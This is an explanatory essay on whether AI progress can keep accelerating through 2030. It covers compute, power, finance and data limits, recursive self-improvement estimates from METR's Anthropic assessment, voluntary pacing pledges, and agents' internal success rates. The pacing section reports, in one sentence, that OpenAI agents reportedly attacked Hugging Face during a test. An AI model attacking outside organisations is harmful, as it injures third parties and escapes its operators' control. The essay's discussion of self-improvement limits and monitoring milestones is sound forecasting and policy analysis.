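### Could training runs keep growing until 2030?

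In 2024 the amount of computation used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated how long power, chips, data and the speed of communication between chips would allow this growth to continue. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be possible by 2030. GPT-4's training used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so such a run would be about 10,000 times larger, roughly the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

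| Limit | Supply available by 2030 | Largest possible run, in operations |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million, counted as Nvidia H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Text, images, audio and video | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays within the run | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

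The delays arise because each training step has to finish before the next begins. Extra chips let a developer process more text in each step, but beyond a certain point this brings little benefit, and a bigger model needs more steps.

Epoch AI expected power to run short first. Its estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train on 16,000 chips. Including cooling and other equipment, each chip needed 1,700 watts, so the whole run needed 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as many operations. Epoch AI expected more efficient chips to cut the power needed by a factor of 4, less precise arithmetic by 2, and a longer run by 3. With a combined factor of 24, the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

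That is little more than 1% of the electricity the United States generates on average. Delivering it all to one place is difficult, since even aluminium smelters rarely use much more than a gigawatt. Developers can spread a run over several sites, or pay for new power stations if they plan three to five years ahead. Time is a bigger obstacle than price, because Epoch AI put the cost of that power infrastructure at about 40% of the cost of the chips.

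Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a September 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, again concluded that scaling would probably continue through 2030. The largest data centre has been doubling every seven months, a little slower than the old trend of fourfold growth a year but close enough to support that conclusion.

However, companies don't have to use all this capacity for one training run. If the largest runs had grown fourfold each year since GPT-4, they would have reached about 2.6 × 10²⁷ operations by September 2026. An Anthropic co-founder said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶. That statement doesn't cover unreleased models and may not cover the largest released ones, so the frontier may be closer to the trend than the statement suggests. Still, Anthropic improved its models quickly in 2026 while training most of them with far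 less computation than the trend predicted. The physical limits for 2030 may matter less than they seemed to in 2024, and training efficiency may matter more.

### Borrowed money

Money may run short before electricity does. At the end of 2026, Anthropic is spending about $40 billion a year on computation. If that rate kept quadrupling every year, it would reach $2.6 trillion after three years, or about 8% of the current US economy. Growth that fast almost certainly has to end this decade, unless AI has transformed the economy by then.

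Much of the money already comes from lenders. The Bank of England estimates that large technology companies' AI-related bond sales will more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, around 8% of all bonds sold by companies with good credit ratings (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). The Bank puts the largest cloud companies' potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, including debt, leases, guarantees and promises to buy equipment (Faisal, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, 2026). That figure measures commitments, and the companies would lose all of it only in an extremely bad case.

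The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chip maker's products. If the AI company then earns less than expected, the chip maker loses both a customer and part of its investment, and lenders to both companies may also lose money. The Bank notes that in 2026 investors have repeatedly changed their minds about AI companies' future earnings while interest rates have risen, and that AI investment may itself be pushing up borrowing costs.

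The Bank is warning about risks to the financial system, not forecasting that AI investment will fall. If lenders pulled back, companies would cancel or postpone new data centres, but the existing ones would keep running. Even in the worst row of the opening table, where computation stops growing, effective compute still triples each year. A financial crisis would probably slow progress within a year or two, as planned data centres failed to open, and researchers would also have fewer chips for the experiments that lead to better methods.

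### The stock of human text

Developers can build more chips, but people write new text only slowly. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated that people have published about 300 trillion tokens of usable text, after adjusting for quality and for the benefit of training models on the same text several times. They expected developers to run out of it between 2026 and 2032.

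A short calculation gives a date in the middle of that range. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, training text should grow with the square root of computation, so if computation quadruples every year, the text doubles. Going from 15 trillion tokens to the full stock of 300 trillion takes 4.3 doublings, which gives late 2028. If the stock is twice as large, the date is one year later. If computation for training runs has grown more slowly than 4 times a year, as the figures for Claude suggest, the text will last longer.

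Video, images and audio would help somewhat, and Epoch AI thought they might triple the data available. Companies also hold a great deal of private text, but using people's messages and documents raises legal and privacy problems.

The other option is for models to write their own training data. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained each generation of models on the output of the previous one. The models gradually lost the rarer kinds of text and then became useless. But this experiment replaced the human text, which a sensible developer would keep. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues added synthetic text to the original data, and the models did not collapse.

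Synthetic rewordings of human text can also make its facts easier for models to learn, though they add no new facts. *Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, compared two ways of teaching a model from encyclopedia articles. A model trained on the same text ten times answered 23.8% of a set of short factual questions correctly, while one trained once on each of ten different rewordings answered 28.9% correctly.

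Reinforcement learning needs less human text because the model learns from its own attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the clearest early example, an experimental model called R1-Zero. It had no human-written solutions to imitate during reinforcement learning, yet its score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. This method requires training environments, which are sets of tasks with a place to attempt them and a way to score the result. Developers can make many of these for programming and mathematics, but making them is much harder for work that only an expert can judge. Skill gained in one subject also doesn't reliably carry over to others.

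So far there is little sign of a data shortage. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell fastest in 2026, just as the predicted period of data exhaustion began. But OpenAI measured that loss on code, where synthetic data should work best because code is easy to check. A shortage could appear first in other subjects.

### How much computation better methods save

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by comparing how much computation an old method and a new one need to reach the same result. If a model from 2024 needs 9 × 10²² operations to reach a certain loss and a model from 2026 needs 10²², efficiency has grown ninefold in two years, or threefold per year.

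Companies rarely run such clean comparisons in public, so Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated the trend from more than 200 results published from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a scaling law that let each parameter and each token of text become more useful every year. The computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Efficiency therefore grew about 2.8-fold a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3.

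Over the whole period, that adds up to a gain of about 22,000-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the sources of this gain by removing modern improvements from small models and measuring how much worse the models became. The improvements they tested explained less than a tenfold gain. Adding others from the published literature brought the total to under 100-fold, leaving most of the gain unexplained.

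The missing gains mostly depended on scale. Around 2017, researchers began replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grows with computation. After allowing for this, they could explain a 6,930-fold gain, most of which came from the change from LSTMs to transformers.

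Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks in proportion to 1/C^0.05 with an old method and 1/C^0.07 with a new one, where C is computation and the two methods are equal at C = 1. The old method then needs C^1.4 to match what the new one achieves with C. That is about 16 times as much computation at C = 1,000 and about 250 times as much at C = 1,000,000. Someone who measured efficiency at both points would record a large improvement even if no new method had been invented in between.

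This makes the multiplication in the opening example less reliable, because it treats computation and efficiency as separate. If much of the measured gain in efficiency comes from running old inventions at larger scale, slower growth in computation will also slow efficiency gains. The fourth row of the table allows for this by also reducing efficiency growth to 2 times, which slows progress by 56% instead of 40%. People who work with small models may also have seen much less progress in methods than the usual figure implies.

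Estimates differ for other reasons too. Better training text makes a model look more efficient, although some people would count that as an improvement in data. Most estimates based on loss leave out reinforcement learning, and the estimates Ho, Denain and colleagues made with their benchmark index were somewhat higher. A single comparison, such as Magic's fiftyfold saving over DeepSeek, can also be far from the average. Threefold a year is a reasonable middle estimate for the past decade, but I wouldn't be surprised if the rate in 2026 were twice that or more.

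### Was reinforcement learning a one-off?

A sceptic can accept all these growth rates and still expect a slowdown, arguing that benchmark scores improved quickly after 2024 because developers scaled up reinforcement learning from almost nothing, which they can't do again.

If reinforcement learning used 1% as much computation as pretraining in late 2024 and grew tenfold every six months, while pretraining grew fourfold a year, the two would be equal after about 17 months, in early 2026. Reinforcement learning could then grow only as fast as total training computation. Its growth would fall from 100-fold a year to about fourfold, a 70% slowdown on a logarithmic scale. Some developers may have reached this point sooner, since xAI announced in July 2025 that Grok 4 had used about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

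The arithmetic is sound, and the boost to growth must end. But if that boost had been the main cause of recent progress, progress should have slowed noticeably in 2026. Instead, the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 158.6 in March to 174 in November. Even if three of those points came from drift in the index, the record rose at about 19 points a year, compared with 14 on the trend line for reasoning models. METR's time horizons also kept growing fast.

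Sceptics can reply that a second one-off gain took over from the first. OpenAI seems to have caught up on neglected pretraining in 2026, and that backlog will run out too. This may well be right, but it weakens their forecast of a slowdown, because if developers have found a new source of fast gains each time an old one ran down, the end of any one source is weak evidence about overall progress. A slowdown would be more likely if pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer thinking all reached their limits at about the same time.

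Outsiders can't check how near these limits are, because companies rarely reveal how they divide their chips between pretraining, reinforcement learning, experiments and customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes making compute allocation a public measure. If several companies published it every quarter, we could see whether reinforcement learning still has room to grow.

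### What agents cost to run

Better results may also depend on spending more each time someone uses a model. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2026), Toby Ord used METR's data to compare the cost of running agents with the time humans would take to do the same tasks. A model's time horizon grows with its budget and then levels off, so work near the limit of its ability is especially expensive. Ord found moderate evidence that the cost of doing an hour's worth of human work is rising exponentially, and that some models at their limits cost nearly as much as people. If so, AI may be able to do month-long tasks years before most employers can afford to use it for them.

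By contrast, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research concludes in *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* that most of the gains on METR's tasks did not come from higher spending on inference. A comment on the analysis proposes an easy check, which is whether costs have doubled faster than time horizons.

Longer tasks should cost more, so a higher cost per task does not by itself show that improvement came from spending more. If one model does a one-hour task for $5 and its successor does an eight-hour task for $40, the cost per task has risen eightfold, but an hour of work still costs $5. If the eight-hour task costs $160 instead, an hour of work costs $20, and some of the improvement came from spending more.

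Redwood's view seems more likely to be right about the overall trend, because the price of a given result falls so quickly. Ord's argument is stronger for the hardest tasks a new model can do, which set the records on METR's chart.

Even if agents are affordable, the supply of chips could limit how many can run. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power of its chips grew 2.6-fold. If the longest tasks become 10 times longer each year and use 10 times as many tokens, the world could run fewer than half as many of them at once as a year earlier, though it would still get 4.6 times as much work out of them. In May, Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply, which suggests that prices may fall more slowly than costs for a while.

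### Deliberate limits

Developers could also slow down on purpose. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. The signatories included Pachocki of OpenAI and Kaplan of Anthropic.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. The essay proposes that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that the United States then seek agreement with China. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that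 Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the idea within nine hours.

Amodei writes that pacing doesn't mean halting training and that "progress will still seem fast". According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he considers a speed limit on self-improving AI one of the hardest things for rival countries to agree on.

The White House followed with an accord on 29 September. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and publish plans for technical controls by the end of the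 month. They are to put minimum internal standards in place by the end of January.

All of these pledges are voluntary, and none limits how much computation a company may use, how capable its models may become or how soon it may build the next one. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish safety frameworks but sets no speed limit. Congress has mostly failed to pass AI legislation (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*), though this could change when Democrats take control of both houses in January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines a law for them to consider, which would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development.

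Some companies have slowed down anyway. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote on 30 November that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Amodei disclosed a training delay at Anthropic the same day, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). We can't learn much about the effect from benchmark trends. At 14 points a year, a two-month pause would set a company back between two and three points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about as much as the index may have drifted in 2026.

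Pachocki's proposal comes closest to a measurable limit. Companies would agree not to train models beyond a certain pretraining loss until they reached a specific milestone in monitoring AI behaviour. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI, so one limit on loss per token would treat the two companies differently. Companies could correct for that by measuring loss per character on the same text. Kaplan has a more serious objection, that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to scale up reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such a limit would help, but less than other ways of slowing down.

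Competition also limits how much companies can slow down. Amodei argues that American companies can't slow down by more than their lead over China, because Chinese developers would overtake them. By October the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, were six to seven months behind the leading closed models on cybersecurity. If that is a fair measure of the lead, a slowdown without China could delay progress by about half a year. A longer one would need an agreement with China, which nobody has yet negotiated.

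## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

AI can do some of the research that improves AI, whereas chips, electricity and money come from outside. Extending a trend line from past scores means assuming that the causes of progress will keep growing as they did before. If better models also speed up the work of making the next ones, the line may underestimate future scores. But if each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI's help may only be enough to keep progress at its old pace.

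### A feedback loop with one parameter

Suppose AI does all the research, the number of chips is fixed, and progress means making AI more efficient. Each time efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research. But researchers find the easiest ideas first, so each doubling takes k times as much work as the one before. Then

next doubling time = last doubling time × k / 2.

The table shows the months each doubling takes if the first takes a year.

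| k | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12 | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | 18 | 27 | 41 |

Growth speeds up if k is below 2, stays steady if k is exactly 2, and gradually dies away if k is above 2. With k at 1.5, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, so something the formula leaves out would have to stop them. Researchers call this kind of loop recursive self-improvement (RSI).

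The loop is weaker while people do most of the research. If AI does a fifth of it, doubling AI's output raises the total by only 20%, and growth speeds up only if k is below 1.2. So even if k stays the same, the loop can have little effect for years and then speed up growth as AI takes over more of the research.

Experiments also need chips, however many researchers there are. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

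labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Doubling labour alone then speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Even if AI did all the labour, growth would speed up only if k were below 1.46, and the first row of the table would instead show a very slow decline. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) adds that the practical difficulty of fitting AI into a company's work could weaken the loop.

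Past trends already include diminishing returns. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that companies used to offset diminishing returns by hiring more researchers and buying more chips. So a trend fitted to past data will underestimate future progress only if AI makes total research effort grow faster than hiring and new chips used to.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

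The most detailed outside investigation of this question is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models.

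The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the AECI's slope since October 2025 with its slope from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |
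| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, plausibly 1.3 or 3 |

The overall judgement covers only well-specified tasks, and METR considers their link to broader ability uncertain. The factor of two also depends on the index's scale, as does any rate of progress measured in index points.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast, AI has added 0.8 to the old rate of 1, and other causes have added 0.2. At the bottom of METR's range, AI would have added about 0.24. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it thinks causes other than AI probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025. AI still can't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

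Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it.

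There are still some reasons to trust METR's judgement. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was probably not looking for evidence to confirm one. METR also disclosed that a team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Anthropic reached a similar figure. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2", but Brinsa reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two, which the company thought more likely too high than too low. The two estimates rest on much of the same data, though, so their agreement is only modest support.

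The difference between "just below two" and "about two" matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two. According to Cotra, Anthropic crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agrees that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

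### Did large-scale reinforcement learning arrive late?

nostalgebraist's suspicion that large-scale reinforcement learning sped up OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic a year later would explain the same numbers. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the one from reasoning models, the industry's record should now be rising at about four times its original rate, and it isn't. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before the change, so it was also slightly faster afterwards and took the lead.

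METR's lower figure of 1.4 fits this explanation well. When METR includes every developer's models, OpenAI's fast progress from 2024 raises the earlier rate, so the later acceleration looks smaller. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

The timing also supports nostalgebraist's view, at least for the start of the acceleration. Anthropic's September post on measuring the pace of AI development estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. So Claude was leading almost none of this work when the slope changed in October 2025. It could still have helped by writing code for the people who led the work, but that seems unlikely to have doubled the rate of progress. If METR is right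 about the present, AI must have become the main cause later, as other causes faded. That is possible, but AI would have had to replace them at about the right time to keep progress fast.

Other evidence counts against reinforcement learning as the whole explanation. Pretraining comes before reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning can't explain the 2026 break in pretraining loss that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured at OpenAI and that Anthropic's record also seems to show. Anthropic's Sonnet models had also improved with almost no change in loss well before October 2025, so Anthropic was already gaining from training after pretraining. nostalgebraist could reply that this training was still small-scale.

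METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle the matter, because a company can move chips from pretraining to reinforcement learning without using more in total. According to a passage Mowshowitz quotes, METR saw how much compute Anthropic used for each kind of training, so it could have tested nostalgebraist's explanation. But those figures aren't public.

### A jump, a steeper slope, or both

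The scores of unreleased models keep rising along a steeper line, and including recent ones raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. This continued rise helps rule out a single jump in model size, which could also make a trend look steeper. Mowshowitz writes that the public models can be described as a jump when Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models, appeared, with the same rate of progress before and after.

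dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump and a steeper slope together fit quite well. With a jump at Mythos, the later slope is 1.63 times the earlier one. If the steeper line starts ten weeks after an early version of Mythos became available, to give researchers time to benefit from using it, the figure is 1.69. dprkay's own view is that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently. The data are noisy enough that dprkay also allows for a single straight line.

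None of this refutes nostalgebraist, since large-scale reinforcement learning could also produce a lasting change in slope. The unreleased models show that Anthropic's progress really is faster, which helps with extrapolation, but they are weak evidence of why.

OpenAI provides a better test because its researchers also use agents heavily, so its progress should accelerate a second time if AI assistance is now a powerful cause. Its best score on the public ECI rose about 15 points a year between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. From then to GPT-6 Astra in September, it rose 15 points a year with Astra's original score of 166, or 21 with the revised score of 169. These estimates are too uncertain to show or rule out a second acceleration. Results from several more models from both companies would help, because progress should keep accelerating if the gains from AI assistance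 compound, while the arrival of reinforcement learning should change the rate only once.

Reinforcement learning should eventually give smaller gains as well. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after METR's January update, predicted that growth in time horizons would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of computing budgets. In November 2026, time horizons were still growing about tenfold a year, the same rate as when the post appeared. The forecast also covers 2027, but if growth stays this fast through that year, reinforcement learning alone will be a less plausible explanation.

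### How much faster would researchers have to be?

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains that AI has to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two to double the pace of progress, because progress comes from larger training runs as well as better methods. In the earlier example, better methods multiply effective compute by 3 each year and larger training runs multiply it by 4, for a combined factor of 12. Progress is measured on a logarithmic scale, so doubling its pace means multiplying effective compute by 144 (12 × 12) each year. Larger training runs still supply only a factor of 4, so better methods have to supply 36 instead of 3, which means improving about 3.3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of it comes from AI.

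Labour is also only one input to finding better methods. If labour and research compute matter equally, the pace is proportional to the square root of each, so with compute fixed, Cotra's range of a 2 to 3 times speed-up would take 4 to 9 times as much labour. Because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra thinks the speed-up in labour may now have to be about tenfold, as if researchers had ten days for every calendar day.

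Researchers' estimates of their own speed-up are poor evidence. Anthropic's staff have informally put theirs at about twelvefold, close to Cotra's figure. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and criticised its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. METR's previous research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. A researcher may feel ten times faster because the tedious parts have gone, even if the slow parts take as long as before.

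An experiment can measure the speed-up more directly. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave participants eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model, and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is a substantial gain between models, but the pilot had no group working without AI, so it can't confirm or refute the tenfold figure. It also used a single task with a clear measure of success, while much research has neither a fixed goal nor a score.

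Tadepalli thinks METR credits AI with too much of the speedup in AI progress. If AI makes researchers several times more productive, they will have more ideas to test, so a sensible company will also give them more chips for experiments. Suppose AI-assisted labour and research compute both grow to four times their old trends. In Tadepalli's model, the extra labour speeds up progress by a factor of 4^0.55, or 2.1, and the extra compute by a factor of 4^0.45, or 1.9. Labour therefore accounts for 55% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. AI's share is smaller if some of the extra labour comes from hiring, and Tadepalli concludes that it is below half.

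For a forecast, Tadepalli's distinction matters more than how much credit AI gets. If the recent acceleration needed a rapid increase in research compute, it will be hard to repeat once money or chips run short. That holds even if the company bought the extra chips because AI had made them more useful, which would make AI partly responsible for those too.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the loop into three links: more capable models supply more research labour, more labour produces more effective research, and more research produces more capable models. METR's assessment greatly raised Davidson's estimate of the first link but raised the estimate of the second less. Davidson reasons that progress doubled in speed without a compute shortage stopping it, which contradicts the most pessimistic views of that bottleneck, but that the shortage could still come later. Tadepalli's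 argument weakens this conclusion, because the doubling is a fair test of the bottleneck only if research compute did not grow much at the same time.

Davidson also argues that if AI assistance did not cause the faster progress, ordinary research must have been more productive than people thought. nostalgebraist's explanation would therefore make it less likely that AI is already speeding up its own development, but it would also suggest that AI will bring more progress once it can do the research.

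*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This claim is very important for extrapolating the trend, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

### More agents, more code, more experiments

Companies can measure activity more easily than progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that its researchers write code faster, run more experiments and often use several agents at once. OpenAI also said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents were doing three days' work for every day its human researchers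 worked.

Spending on agents rose just as quickly. dprkay estimates from an OpenAI chart that a researcher at the 90th percentile of use spent $7,500 a day in mid-August, twice as much as five weeks earlier. By November the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), although agents completed only 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them. Spending that doubled every five weeks would rise more than a thousandfold in a year, so this growth has to slow soon. dprkay thinks OpenAI's real costs may be only a tenth of the listed prices, but that would leave room for just a few more doublings.

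OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures because AI research has many possible bottlenecks. Suppose coding takes 40% of a project's time, and the rest is spent choosing questions, waiting for training runs and interpreting the results. If agents make the coding ten times faster, the project takes 64% as long, so research is about 1.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would make research only 1.7 times as fast. Researchers also tend to run their most promising experiments first, so the extra experiments that agents make possible will probably teach them less on average.

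OpenAI's November update, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), counts lines of code, experiments and the company's own version of the ECI as outputs. Only the index measures whether the models got better. The code and experiments that individuals produce are, for the company, steps toward a better model. Similarly, Anthropic's figure of 26% is the share of work that Claude leads, as judged by Anthropic's own models, and that work may be more routine than the rest.

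Chan and colleagues note that most benchmarks test software engineering and leave out the choice of which ideas to pursue. They cite an early experiment on this skill by Wen and colleagues (2025), which found that AI systems could predict which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. A fuller test could let each model design experiments and draw conclusions from the results. The same coding agent would run the experiments for every model, so that better coding couldn't raise a model's score.

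Choosing experiments better could ease the bottleneck that Tadepalli and Davidson worry about. If AI helped a company learn twice as much from each experiment, that would be like doubling its research chips, which in Tadepalli's model would make software progress about 37% faster. But picking the better of two ideas is a much smaller task than planning a months-long research programme that uses thousands of chips.

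## Benchmark results compared with real work

OpenAI's researchers give their agents tasks that nobody designed as a test, so the outcomes are a useful check on benchmark scores. In a report of 18 November 2026, OpenAI grouped these tasks by how long they would take a person and estimated how many the agents finished without human help. The table shows these estimates, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

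| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates at least doubled in seven months. They are still low for a company whose best model, according to METR's chart, can do tasks that take a person about a working week.

Agents' success rates also varied widely by task. Between 1 August and 18 October, they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Programming is one of the fields where benchmark scores have risen most, so high scores on coding tests don't guarantee success with a company's own software.

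### How OpenAI counts a success

In a September report, OpenAI said it used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. It updated the method for the November comparison, but any method like this has to deal with unclear outcomes. Suppose 30 of every 100 tasks have one. If agents succeed at 46% of the other 70 but only 20% of the unclear ones, their true success rate is 38%. Leaving out unclear cases also makes the sample more like a benchmark, because the remaining tasks have results that are easier to check.

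OpenAI warns that the figures can also change because researchers delegate different work. If agents did only two kinds of work, monitoring at 79% success and inference code at 25%, and monitoring grew from a fifth of the tasks to half, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 52% without the agents improving at either. This is a realistic worry, since OpenAI's September report shows agents doing much more monitoring in August than in January. But researchers were also handing over more high-level and long tasks, and if those were harder than earlier tasks of the same length, the figures understate the improvement.

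A task can still succeed for the researcher when the agent needs human help. In the six months before the September report, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Agents have also taken over some support work. OpenAI's researchers post fewer requests in one of the main channels for technical help from other teams, and one team has stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting experiments.

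The November report also included a survey of 101 people. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If a team's output is proportional to its size, this implies agents make each remaining person at least 1.67 times as productive. That is a large gain, but far below the tenfold speed-up in labour that Cotra thinks Anthropic may now need to double its pace of progress. The question was also hypothetical. In interviews, OpenAI's researchers complained about "AI slop" and criticised the agents' research judgement.

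### Naam's 33-fold gap

Three days after OpenAI's report, Ramez Naam used its figures to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. Naam, a futurist and novelist known for early predictions about solar power and batteries, had already written a sceptical essay on self-improving AI, *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026).

The newer essay uses the 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes successfully 80% of the time. Naam estimated this horizon from models' ECI scores and compared it with horizons based on internal data from OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the benchmark-based horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes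 at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

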